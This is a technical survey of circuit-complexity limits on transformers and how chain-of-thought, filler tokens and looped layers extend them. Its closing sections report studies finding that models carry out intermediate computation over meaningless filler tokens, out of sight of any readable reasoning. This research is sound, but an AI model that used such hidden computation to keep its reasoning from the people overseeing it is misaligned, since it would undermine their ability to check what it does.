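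A problem can be in TC0 even if the usual procedure for solving it is sequential. Long division produces one digit at a time, and each digit depends on the remainder left by the last, but division is in TC0. The proof for uniform circuits dates only from the early 2000s. In 1980 nobody knew how to divide with a shallow network, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no shallow network could.

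### The conjectures in December 2026

All four conjectures remain unproved. Krishnan and Mossel call superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits "a central open problem", and the known results are much weaker. Researchers have proved that an explicit function needs roughly n^1.5 gates in threshold circuits of depth two, but they have no strong bound for depth three. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results OpenAI had released by October 7, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns TC0 versus NC1.

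Barrington's construction gives one reason to believe that TC0 and NC1 differ. It turns any NC1 computation into a list of cup shuffles, each depending on at most one input bit. If tracking the cups were in TC0, circuits of some fixed depth, say 20, would do it at every length, and circuits of about the same depth would then solve everything in NC1, including everything in TC0. Making TC0 circuits deeper than that could reduce their size but would not let them solve more problems. Most complexity theorists find this implausible, and decades of attempts to find such circuits have failed, but this evidence does not prove that the two classes differ.

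The *natural proofs* barrier of Razborov and Rudich partly explains the lack of a proof. The arguments that worked against AC0 in the 1980s use a property that separates functions with small circuits from typical random functions and can be tested efficiently from a function's full table of values. TC0 circuits can apparently compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. An argument of this kind against TC0 would provide such a test, so none can work if the cryptographic assumptions behind these functions hold.

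The November 2026 proofs that VP differs from VNP show that the permanent, a polynomial like the determinant but without its minus signs, needs algebraic circuits of more than polynomial size. They use a different method, and Aaronson points out that it ends in a diagonalization, which should let the proofs avoid the barrier. Diagonalization is an old technique that constructs a problem on which every machine on a list gives at least one wrong answer.

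In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow argues that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, so it may not lead to a separation of TC0 from NC1. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. He points out that deciding whether some input makes a two-level AND-OR circuit output 1 is NP-complete, while it is easy to check whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by trying random numbers.

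Results on matrix multiplication show the same gap. OpenAI proved in November that arithmetic circuits for multiplying two n × n matrices need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no such proof for Boolean circuits.

A lemma in the same OpenAI paper does apply to Boolean circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found in it the first superlinear lower bound on circuit size for a problem of this kind. The problem is element distinctness, which asks whether all the items in a list are different, and the bound is n times a power of log n. The result is a landmark for circuit theory, but it bounds only size, and element distinctness is in AC0, since a shallow circuit can compare every pair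 of items at once. A general size bound also couldn't prove that the cups problem lies outside TC0, because a circuit that follows n shuffles one by one needs only about n gates. That circuit is deep, so a proof has to use TC0's limit on depth.

Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that a lower bound of just n^(1+ε) wires, with the same ε > 0 at every constant depth, would separate TC0 from NC1. Suppose constant-depth circuits could follow m shuffles with m³ wires. We could then divide a list of n shuffles into n^0.95 blocks of n^0.05 shuffles each. Each block needs n^0.15 wires, so all the blocks together need n^1.1, and twenty rounds of this reduce the list to a single shuffle. So if TC0 circuits can follow the cups at all, they can do it with only slightly more than a linear number of wires.

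Experts disagree about what to expect next, though their public predictions concern P and NP. Aaronson described a feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Eight days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself settle any of the four conjectures, because everything in P could still have shallow circuits, but the proof's methods might help.

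### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026 a hardness assumption that researchers had used since 1999 turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time is polynomial apart from a factor of

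2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which refutes ETH and with it the strong version, SETH.

Whether TC0 equals NC1 is a separate question from ETH. ETH concerns the time needed to solve an NP-complete problem, whereas every problem in NC1 already has a fast algorithm and the open question is how shallow its circuits can be. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore be no evidence either way on whether the cup-tracking problem is in TC0.

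Some results on the running time of attention did depend on SETH. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde argued in 2022 that no method of computing attention can be substantially faster than comparing all n² pairs of tokens unless SETH is false. In 2023 Alman and Song showed that approximate attention takes nearly linear time if the numbers in the query and key vectors are small enough and, under SETH, nearly quadratic time once they grow in proportion to √(log n). Both lower bounds have lost their support but may still be true. As Computational Complexity points out, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The TC0 bound on a forward pass doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

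The episode is mainly a reason to base the inference about reasoning tokens on weaker assumptions. ETH looked solid because many able people had looked for an algorithm and found none, and TC0 ≠ NC1 looks solid for the same kind of reason. A TC0 circuit family for the five-cups problem would refute TC0 ≠ NC1 just as abruptly. Refuting TC0 ≠ P would take far more, because it would require shallow circuits for every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm.

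### Limits that need no conjecture

A few problems are provably outside uniform TC0. Everything in uniform TC0 can be solved with logarithmic memory, and a classical theorem shows that polynomial memory allows strictly more. One forward pass at log precision therefore cannot decide every logical formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", a problem complete for polynomial memory. But problems this hard are of little use in the argument about written steps, because researchers expect that models writing only polynomially many tokens cannot solve them either.

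Unconditional results about easier problems depend on restricting the transformer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) shows that for any transformer with unique hard attention and any sufficiently long input, fixing a small share of the bits, say 1%, can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others. The fixed bits are chosen to attract the attention heads. Parity depends on every bit that remains free, so the transformer must get it wrong on some inputs.

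Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. If the model's attention scores stay within fixed limits, each of n positions gets a weight of at most a constant divided by n, so the effect of changing one token on the final vector shrinks in the same proportion. Flipping one bit reverses the parity, so on long inputs the model's outputs for odd and even inputs must be close. The model therefore cannot answer with high confidence, but it can still be correct if the small difference has the right sign. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that computes parity correctly at every length.

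Krishnan and Mossel obtained a limit at every depth by requiring exact real-valued output. Their network receives n bits, each of which decides whether one of the first n prime numbers enters a product, and it must output the square root of that product. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, needs width w and depth d such that wᵈ is at least about 2ⁿ. For 1,000 bits and ten layers, that is a width of around 2¹⁰⁰. The 2ⁿ possible square roots are so unrelated that no rational combination of some of them yields another, while the network can only add up contributions from about wᵈ paths. If the answer may be rounded, even to a million digits for large n, the problem falls back into TC0. Krishnan and Mossel also prove that a similar limit for yes-or-no answers and weights of limited precision would put an explicit problem outside TC0, because two ReLU units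 can imitate a threshold gate. (The VC-dimension bounds escape the conjectures too, but they don't exclude problems like the cups.)

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, came closest to the setting that matters for language models by studying decoders with softmax attention and several layers. Their task was function composition, in which the prompt contains a series of lookup tables and the model must look up a starting value in the first, look up the result in the second, and so on. They proved that a decoder with L layers can't chain L tables in one pass unless its width grows as some power of the prompt length n. The proof treats the layers as rounds of communication in which each position can send only a limited number of bits to later positions, and shows that after every round there are still inputs with different answers that the model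 cannot distinguish.

This bound implies that no decoder with a fixed number of layers, fixed width and log precision can solve the task in a single pass if the task allows chains of every length. Some chains will have as many tables as the decoder has layers, and the decoder must then fail on long enough prompts. For this idealized model, the need for something beyond a single pass is proven, not conjectured.

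However, the idealization is narrow. For a chain of any given length, adding one layer exponentially reduces the width needed. The proof also relies on masking. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that proving the same kind of bound for encoders, which have no mask, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Width is the larger problem in practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta measure it as the number of attention heads times the length of each vector times the bits per number. With 64 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, the width is about 4.2 million, more than the 256,000 tokens of a typical context window. The theorem requires only a small power of n, so a model of this size meets the requirement at every prompt length it can accept. The bound therefore doesn't rule out the model chaining the tables in one pass.

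## What written steps add, and how many are needed

A transformer that can write tokens and read them back can run any algorithm if it writes enough tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for polynomial running times by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite list of internal states. At each move, it reads the symbol under the head. A fixed table then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol it writes there, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. Turing machines are slower than ordinary computers, but both can solve the same problems in polynomial time.

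### One token per move

The transformer writes one token for each move. Copying the whole tape every time would take far too much text, so the token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moves. Only finitely many such combinations exist, so a fixed vocabulary covers them. Suppose the first three moves went as follows.

| Move | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Head then moves |
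|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | right |
| 2 | 1 | Y | right |
| 3 | 2 | Z | left |

The transformer then works out move 4.

1. It gets the current state from the token for move 3, which is its latest input.
2. It finds the position of the machine's head by using attention to combine the directions of all earlier moves. Two moves right and one left lead to cell 1.
3. It finds the symbol in that cell by using attention again, to look up the latest move made at cell 1. That was move 2, which wrote Y.
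4. Its feed-forward network, which stores the machine's table, looks up the state and the symbol and produces the next token.

The lookup in step 3 is complicated by the fact that attention computes averages, not sums. At position i the model has the cell number divided by i, so cell 3 appears as 0.3 at position 10 and as 0.075 at position 40. The model can also compute 1/i, which gives it the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.075, 0.025). Both are positive multiples of (3, 1), so layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length, turns them into the same vector. The dot product of two such normalized vectors is 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise. A small correction in favor of later positions makes attention select the most recent visit to the cell.

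The margins are tiny. The dot product is 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1 for cells 1,000 and 1,001. 16-bit numbers can't represent such a small gap, although log-precision numbers can. The construction also relies on average hard attention, for which any margin is enough, and on slightly nonstandard masking and normalization. It proves that suitable weights exist in this idealized architecture, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't mean training would find them.

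The method is simpler for a finite automaton, a machine with states but no tape, because the written tokens are its successive states. The problems these machines solve are called regular languages. For example, tracking the five cups takes 120 states, one for each order. The model reads n shuffles, writes the order after each one, and answers. With about n written tokens, it can therefore solve a problem that it cannot solve in a single forward pass if TC0 ≠ NC1.

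### What each budget allows

Let CoT(t) be the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing at most a constant times t(n) tokens on inputs of length n, and let TIME(t) be the same for moves of a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal place the first class between two of the second kind:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the last term leaves out factors of log n. The first inclusion is the construction above. The second comes from carrying out the transformer's arithmetic on a Turing machine. There are n + t positions, and each attends to at most n + t stored vectors, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 9,000 written ones involves at most 100 million pairs. Memory gives another upper limit. A program can recompute everything except the tokens already written, so it needs memory proportional to t + log n.

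| Tokens written | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, and everything else a Turing machine does in linear time, but nothing that needs more than linear memory |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether one-way corridors connect two rooms |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues then showed that a log-precision transformer with so few steps still can't solve any problem outside TC0, because there are too few possible chains. With a two-token vocabulary and an input of length n, only n³ different texts have length 3·log₂ n. A TC0 circuit can check all of these in parallel, testing whether each token is the one a forward pass would produce, and then take the answer from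 the text that passes. A problem outside TC0 therefore needs more than a logarithmic number of tokens. In practice this excludes very little, since log₂ n is only about 18 for an input of 256,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit with T gates. The model's position encodings store the type of each gate and where its two inputs come from. At each step, attention fetches the two input values and the feed-forward network applies the gate. Constant precision is enough for this, although a single pass at that precision cannot even compute parity on long inputs. The wiring differs for each input length, so the weights do too. With polynomially many tokens, this gives P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits, which is larger than P because the circuits need not be uniform.

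Written steps give a model more to learn from during training, but in a test by Li and colleagues, this extra information didn't make up for missing sequential computation. They trained some transformers to predict the intermediate results without feeding those results back as input. On the cups task, these models mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing one of five, while models that wrote the steps and read them back could solve it.

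Feng and colleagues showed that the steps can look like ordinary school mathematics. Modulo 7, their chain for (5 + 4) × (6 − 2) continues with 2 × (6 − 2), then 2 × 4, then 1. A transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can write such chains for expressions of any length, if its precision grows logarithmically with that length. Four layers are enough for solving linear equations by elimination. Each line of an arithmetic chain copies everything the current operation doesn't change, so the total number of tokens grows roughly as the square of the expression's length.

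Feng and colleagues' result for dynamic programming covers many more tasks. Dynamic programming divides a problem into subproblems and solves them in an order that lets each one reuse earlier answers. To find the edit distance between two words, which is the fewest edits that turn one into the other, you fill in a grid in which each entry depends on at most three neighbors. Two 20-letter words need 21 × 21 = 441 entries. They proved that a transformer of constant size can write out such a grid if it has polynomially many entries and each depends on a bounded number of others. To simplify the proof, they let the model output numbers directly instead of choosing tokens. They also proved, assuming TC0 ≠ P, that a single pass can't check whether a given grammar generates a given string, but they didn't prove that it can't compute edit distance.

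### A hierarchy of budgets

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that a slightly larger budget always allows transformers to solve more problems. For any well-behaved budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)).

Some problems are therefore solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Combined with Merrill and Sabharwal's inclusions, it gives

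CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹),

where r³ is a generous allowance for r² and the logarithmic factors. This separates r tokens from r⁹. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. Suppose that transformers could solve no more with n² tokens than with n.

1. Take any problem that is solvable with n³ tokens, and add m^1.5 stars to each input of length m. The new length N is roughly m^1.5, so the original m³ tokens are only about N².
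2. The padded problem is then in CoT(N²) and, by the assumption, also in CoT(N). Some transformer therefore solves it with about m^1.5 tokens.
3. For the original problem, build a transformer that writes the stars itself and then continues as the one from step 2. It uses a multiple of m^1.5 tokens in total, which is less than m² on long inputs.

Everything solvable with n³ tokens would therefore be solvable with n², and hence with n. Repeating the argument shows the same for n⁵ and then for n⁹, which contradicts the separation already proved. A smaller ε requires more repetitions.

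Hierarchy theorems usually rely on a universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description. Le and colleagues avoided that approach because a transformer has no natural way to take another transformer as input and simulate it.

Padding doesn't work for budgets below n. Step 3 requires the transformer to write more than m stars, which a model limited to √m tokens can't do. The chain of inclusions also fails, because a single pass over the input may take about n² time however small r is. Le and colleagues expect the hierarchy to continue below n but leave this open. For a 50,000-token prompt, this range includes most everyday budgets, such as 500 or 5,000 reasoning tokens.

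### Total work and sequential work

The same results prove that some problems need written steps, without relying on any conjecture about TC0. A Turing machine can simulate a forward pass on n tokens in about n² moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problem can be solved in n³ moves but not in n² moves, even with those factors included. No log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed width can solve this problem in one pass, because simulating that pass would solve the problem in too few moves. A transformer can solve it by writing about n³ tokens to simulate the Turing machine that does. Harder problems need longer chains. If a problem takes about n⁶ moves, a model must write close to n³ tokens, since a Turing machine can simulate the writing of t tokens in about (n + t)² moves.

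*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) makes an argument of this kind and explains why it has few practical uses. The time hierarchy theorem produces artificial problems, such as running a given program on its own text for a set number of steps and then giving the opposite answer. For natural problems in P, such as finding a route through a graph, researchers have almost no unconditional proofs that more than linear time is necessary. A linear bound can't show that reasoning tokens are needed, because a single pass already does more than linear work. For NP-hard problems, the argument shows that no chain of polynomial length is enough unless P = NP.

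This proof also provides no evidence that any task requires a long sequence of dependent operations. If TC0 equaled P, the artificial problem would have constant-depth circuits, so all its work could happen in parallel, but a forward pass would still fail because it performs too few operations. The proof depends only on the number of written tokens, not on what they contain.

The evidence that many short chains of thought can't replace one long chain also rests on a conjecture. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a starting point in a graph connects to exactly one of two targets, and the model must determine which. One chain of polynomial length can always do this. But if some problem in L lies outside TC0, as conjectured, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance. Each short chain stays within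 TC0, and counting the votes adds only one more layer of gates, so the vote does too.

Mirtaheri and colleagues derive exact numbers from a simplified model in which each written step can look up the neighbors of one point in a graph. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 lookups always find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of success is exactly 50%. The paper assumes that transformers explore graphs one lookup at a time and supports this assumption with heuristic arguments.

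### How many steps particular tasks require

A construction shows that a certain number of steps is enough, but a shorter chain might also work. In the cups example, a model could combine three shuffles in one pass and write down only every third arrangement. Proving that a task requires a certain number of steps means ruling out every shorter chain, including those written in a code no person would think of.

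*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the number of written tokens for unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads a single position. Computing the parity of n bits requires a number of tokens proportional to n. The proof uses a stronger version of Hahn's result, in which fixing a small share of the bits leaves every vector computed from the input dependent on at most c of the others. Fixing at most c × heads × layers more bits then fixes any one written token. If the chain were much shorter than the input, one could fix the whole chain, and therefore the answer, while leaving most of the input bits free to vary. But changing any one of those bits changes the parity, so the fixed answer would be wrong for some inputs.

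The argument doesn't apply to every task in which each bit can matter. Deciding whether all n bits are 1 needs no written steps, because a single 0 settles the answer and one attention head can find it. Linear bounds do hold for the median of n numbers and for the middle digit of a product of two n-digit numbers. Amiri and colleagues found chains that come close to these limits. Computing the whole product takes about n·log n tokens with a method based on the Fourier transform, whereas the school method takes about n². Every regular language needs either no steps or linearly many. The cups task needs linearly many, and under this attention rule the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture.

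Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information instead. Their model, which Schnabel and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the text at an arbitrary point. The next token can depend on the earlier part only through a summary of *a* bits and *b* individual tokens, where *a* and *b* are constants. Parity is easy in this model because one bit can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Majority is hard because the summary would need to hold a count, and Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of written tokens must grow at least linearly with the input length. They constructed two inputs that have different answers but give the model the same information at every step, so it writes the same chain for both.

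The two approaches therefore disagree about which tasks need steps, and softmax attention gives a third set of answers.

| Task | Unique hard attention | Constant bandwidth | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | At least proportional to n | None | None |
| Majority of n bits | At least proportional to n | At least proportional to n | None |
| A route through a directed graph with m edges | At least m times the log of the number of points | At least proportional to m | More than log n at log precision, if TC0 ≠ NL |

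With softmax, one attention head can compute majority by averaging all the bits and comparing the result with ½. Chiang and Cholak also construct a softmax transformer that computes parity. The lower bounds for these two tasks come from restricting attention or bandwidth, so they don't show that the architecture of ordinary transformers makes reasoning tokens necessary. Amiri and colleagues defend their restriction by arguing that language models rely heavily on attention heads that focus on a few positions. They leave open whether a more realistic model allows much shorter chains that training can find.

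Some tasks need fewer reasoning tokens than there are tokens in the input. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following k pointers through a table of n entries takes only k tokens, even though the task cannot be solved in one step with constant bandwidth once k grows with n.

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to 101 items. Without reasoning, its accuracy on majority, route finding and a number-matching task soon fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. This fits the lower bounds but is weak evidence for them, since a model that counts items one at a time will use linearly many tokens even if a shorter method exists. A more direct test limited how much the model could write. With limits of 50 and 100 words, the model recovered only part of the lost accuracy on route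 finding and number matching. A limit of 200 words, much less than the model used when it chose the length itself, was enough for near-perfect accuracy on the largest inputs.

Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity and found that they still succeeded on inputs of up to 500 bits when the chain gave only every second or third running result, but not when the gaps were much larger. This is compatible with a linear lower bound, which allows the number of steps to fall by a constant factor.

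### Steps that must work on longer inputs

In all the constructions so far, a researcher chose the weights. A trained model has to learn a procedure from examples and then apply it to inputs longer than any of them, which is called length generalization. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that requiring length generalization can remove the theoretical advantage of written steps.

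An idealized learner sees every correct chain up to some length and picks a simple transformer that reproduces them all, where simplicity favors rules that depend on relative positions and nearby tokens. This learner is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs if the rule for choosing the next token can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. Kraus and colleagues showed that, with a fixed vocabulary, every yes-or-no problem that has such a chain is in TC0. On a problem outside TC0, the learner keeps failing on some longer inputs, however long its training examples become.

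The Turing-machine construction requires the model to find the latest move made at a cell. A C-RASP program can count the moves made there, but it has no general way to pick out the last one. Copying arbitrary strings is another obstacle, and Feng and colleagues' arithmetic chains involve such copying on every line.

Kraus and colleagues solve both problems by changing what the model writes. They give each cell a "signpost", a unique token that accompanies every mention of it. The chain also records changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of just new values. If a cell has changed from 0 to 1 five times and from 1 to 0 four times, it now contains 1, and the model can compute this by counting, without having to find the most recent change. With these two devices, the idealized learner can generalize on anything a Turing machine can compute. The chain's length is at most a constant multiple of the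 machine's running time, plus a term for the input. However, the vocabulary must grow with the input, because every cell needs its own signpost.

Parity is in TC0, so a fixed vocabulary is enough, but the format of the chain still matters. One format that works is to alternate "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until the chain has one more token than the input has 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, the model writes four tokens and correctly ends on "odd". In the experiments, six-layer transformers trained on strings of up to 30 symbols could use this format on strings twice as long, while a more conventional chain failed. In the cups task, signposts alone extended the usable length to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best training runs, so they better reflect what training can achieve than its usual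 results.

Feng and colleagues had earlier reported that a model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Those have at most 20% more operations than the longest training expressions, so the model might still fail on much longer ones.

This is a problem for the argument that circuit complexity shows a need for reasoning tokens. With a fixed vocabulary, written steps are guaranteed to generalize only on problems in TC0, where the circuit bound gives no reason to think that a model needs them. However, the guarantee concerns an idealized learner with standard position encodings, and real models read only a limited amount of text. Kraus and colleagues point out that a window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts, which a finite vocabulary can supply. Huang and colleagues have also proved that gradient-based training can produce chains that generalize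 to longer inputs for tracking permutations, but Kraus and colleagues note that this proof also depends on a growing vocabulary, with a separate identifier for each step.

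## Whether the extra tokens have to say anything

Lower bounds on written steps set a minimum number of tokens but don't restrict what the tokens contain. They are therefore not enough to show that whatever a single pass cannot compute has to appear as text a person can follow. A written step gives a model more positions to compute in, a path from its top layer back to its first, and words a person can read. Other methods provide only some of these.

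| Method | What happens between question and answer | More positions | Path back to the first layer | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler or pause tokens | The text continues with fixed symbols, such as a row of dots | Yes | No | No |
| Looped layers | The model runs the same layers several times over the whole text | No | Yes | No |
| Continuous latent thoughts | The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token | Yes | Yes | No |
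| Chain of thought | The model writes tokens and reads them back | Yes | Yes | Usually |

### Room without depth

Every question gets the same filler, so the model can process the question and all the filler together in one forward pass. The filler adds parallel computation but does not make the computation any deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that log-precision transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can compute exactly what is in TC0. The upper limit follows from their earlier circuit. Adding n² filler tokens to a prompt of n tokens only about doubles the logarithm of its length, so the precision is still logarithmic in n. The circuit's size is still polynomial in n, and its depth is still 3 + (9 + 2a)·d.

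*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows how transformers with filler tokens can compute every function in TC0. The construction appends one pause token for each gate and each wire of a threshold circuit, with position encodings that record how the circuit is connected. Two transformer layers compute each layer of the circuit. One copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the other adds up the values on the wires entering each gate and compares the total with the gate's threshold. A TC0 circuit has a fixed number of layers, so a fixed number of transformer layers is enough.

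Extra blank tokens are useful for a problem such as 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. A list of 100 numbers has 161,700 triples, but attention compares only pairs of positions. With a blank token for each of the 4,950 pairs of numbers, a transformer can check every pair against the rest of the list at the same time.

At constant precision, pause tokens provably increase the set of functions transformers can compute. Transformers with pause tokens compute exactly AC0. Without them, any such transformer can be simulated by circuits whose size is below one fixed power of n, and some AC0 functions need larger circuits. This proof allows different weights for each input length. London and Kanade could not prove a gain at log precision, because a threshold circuit that simulates attention needs about n² wires and the best lower bounds for constant-depth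 threshold circuits exceed n only slightly. They did prove that pause tokens cannot replace layers at constant precision. A model with any given number of layers cannot compute some functions that a deeper model can, even if both get polynomially many pause tokens.

They also tested the idea on parity. A shallow circuit can compute parity by checking n conditions at once: whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. For 1101 the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, and the alternating sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 is 1, which means odd. In a decoder, masking lets only the last input position see the whole input, so there are few places to check these conditions. Adding n pause tokens after the input provides n more positions that see all of it.

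In a two-layer transformer without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and pause tokens with the mask did better still. But each model needed hints during training, which for the pause-token model were the n threshold values. No model trained only on the final answer beat chance. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use the added capacity when it is trained with hints, but not that it would discover the method without them.

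### Filler in large language models

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) noted that in early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. Small transformers could learn to solve 3SUM with dots as filler, but only if their training included worked examples that split the task into parallel pieces. The paper left open whether larger models would learn to use filler on their own.

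Some recent models answer more accurately when given filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer competition math problems without written reasoning, with or without a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. The count raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. GPT-4.1 did not improve significantly. On generated arithmetic problems, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

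Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on expressions with five to seven nested operations and on products of four-digit numbers, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Some of their results follow, as percentages of correct answers without and with filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
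|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

The GPT figures may be biased, because the interface doesn't let researchers write the start of the model's answer. But the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is far larger than any effect of filler in the table. A newer model can do a task without the written steps an older one needed, even with no extra tokens.

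The gains may also have causes other than more room. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, and filler still improved multiplication. Those positions could not have been used to compute the answer, so the improvement must have had another cause, such as a change in how attention spreads over the text. Filler can also disrupt a model's behavior. Lists of animals or colors made Qwen3.5-397B stop using the required answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication dropped to almost zero.

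In other cases the filler positions clearly do hold intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The researchers translated the vectors at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. The first number typically appeared over the early filler dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

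On another task, solving a small system of equations, filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Brauer and colleagues replaced the results stored at the dots with those from a different problem. That problem's answer then rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's candidate outputs, so the final answer depended on the results stored at the dots.

They also compared how the model solved the equations when it answered immediately, with dots, and with written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order as when the model answered immediately, from lower layers to higher ones, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared right before the model wrote it down. The pattern with dots is what the theory predicts for filler, though the comparison is a visual one on a single task.

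Such hidden work can also help a model follow a conditional instruction. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to output "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its compliance on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on even products. This condition is easy to check, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions.

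### Depth without words

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in as its next input. Hao and colleagues' Coconut method instead feeds the final-layer vector at one position into the first layer at the next position. Neither has to reduce its intermediate result to a single token. A fixed number of loops leaves the model in TC0, so the theorems about loops concern loop counts that grow with input length.

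Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compare the methods by matching them to circuits. Building on Li and colleagues, they equate T written steps with a circuit of about T gates, each of which may compute any TC0 function. They equate T loops with a threshold circuit of depth T. Written steps thus count the size of a computation, and loops count its depth. (Both results allow polynomial width and separate weights for each input length.)

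The difference is large when much of the work can run in parallel. To follow 1,024 shuffles of the cups, a looped model can combine adjacent shuffles in pairs and finish in about ten loops, while a chain that records the order after every shuffle takes 1,024 tokens. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2026), Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on a task of this type with 64 moves. The looped model was at chance with four loops and perfect with six, which is log₂ 64. Chain of thought was at chance with 16 steps and perfect with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy and 64 written steps gave 82.5%.

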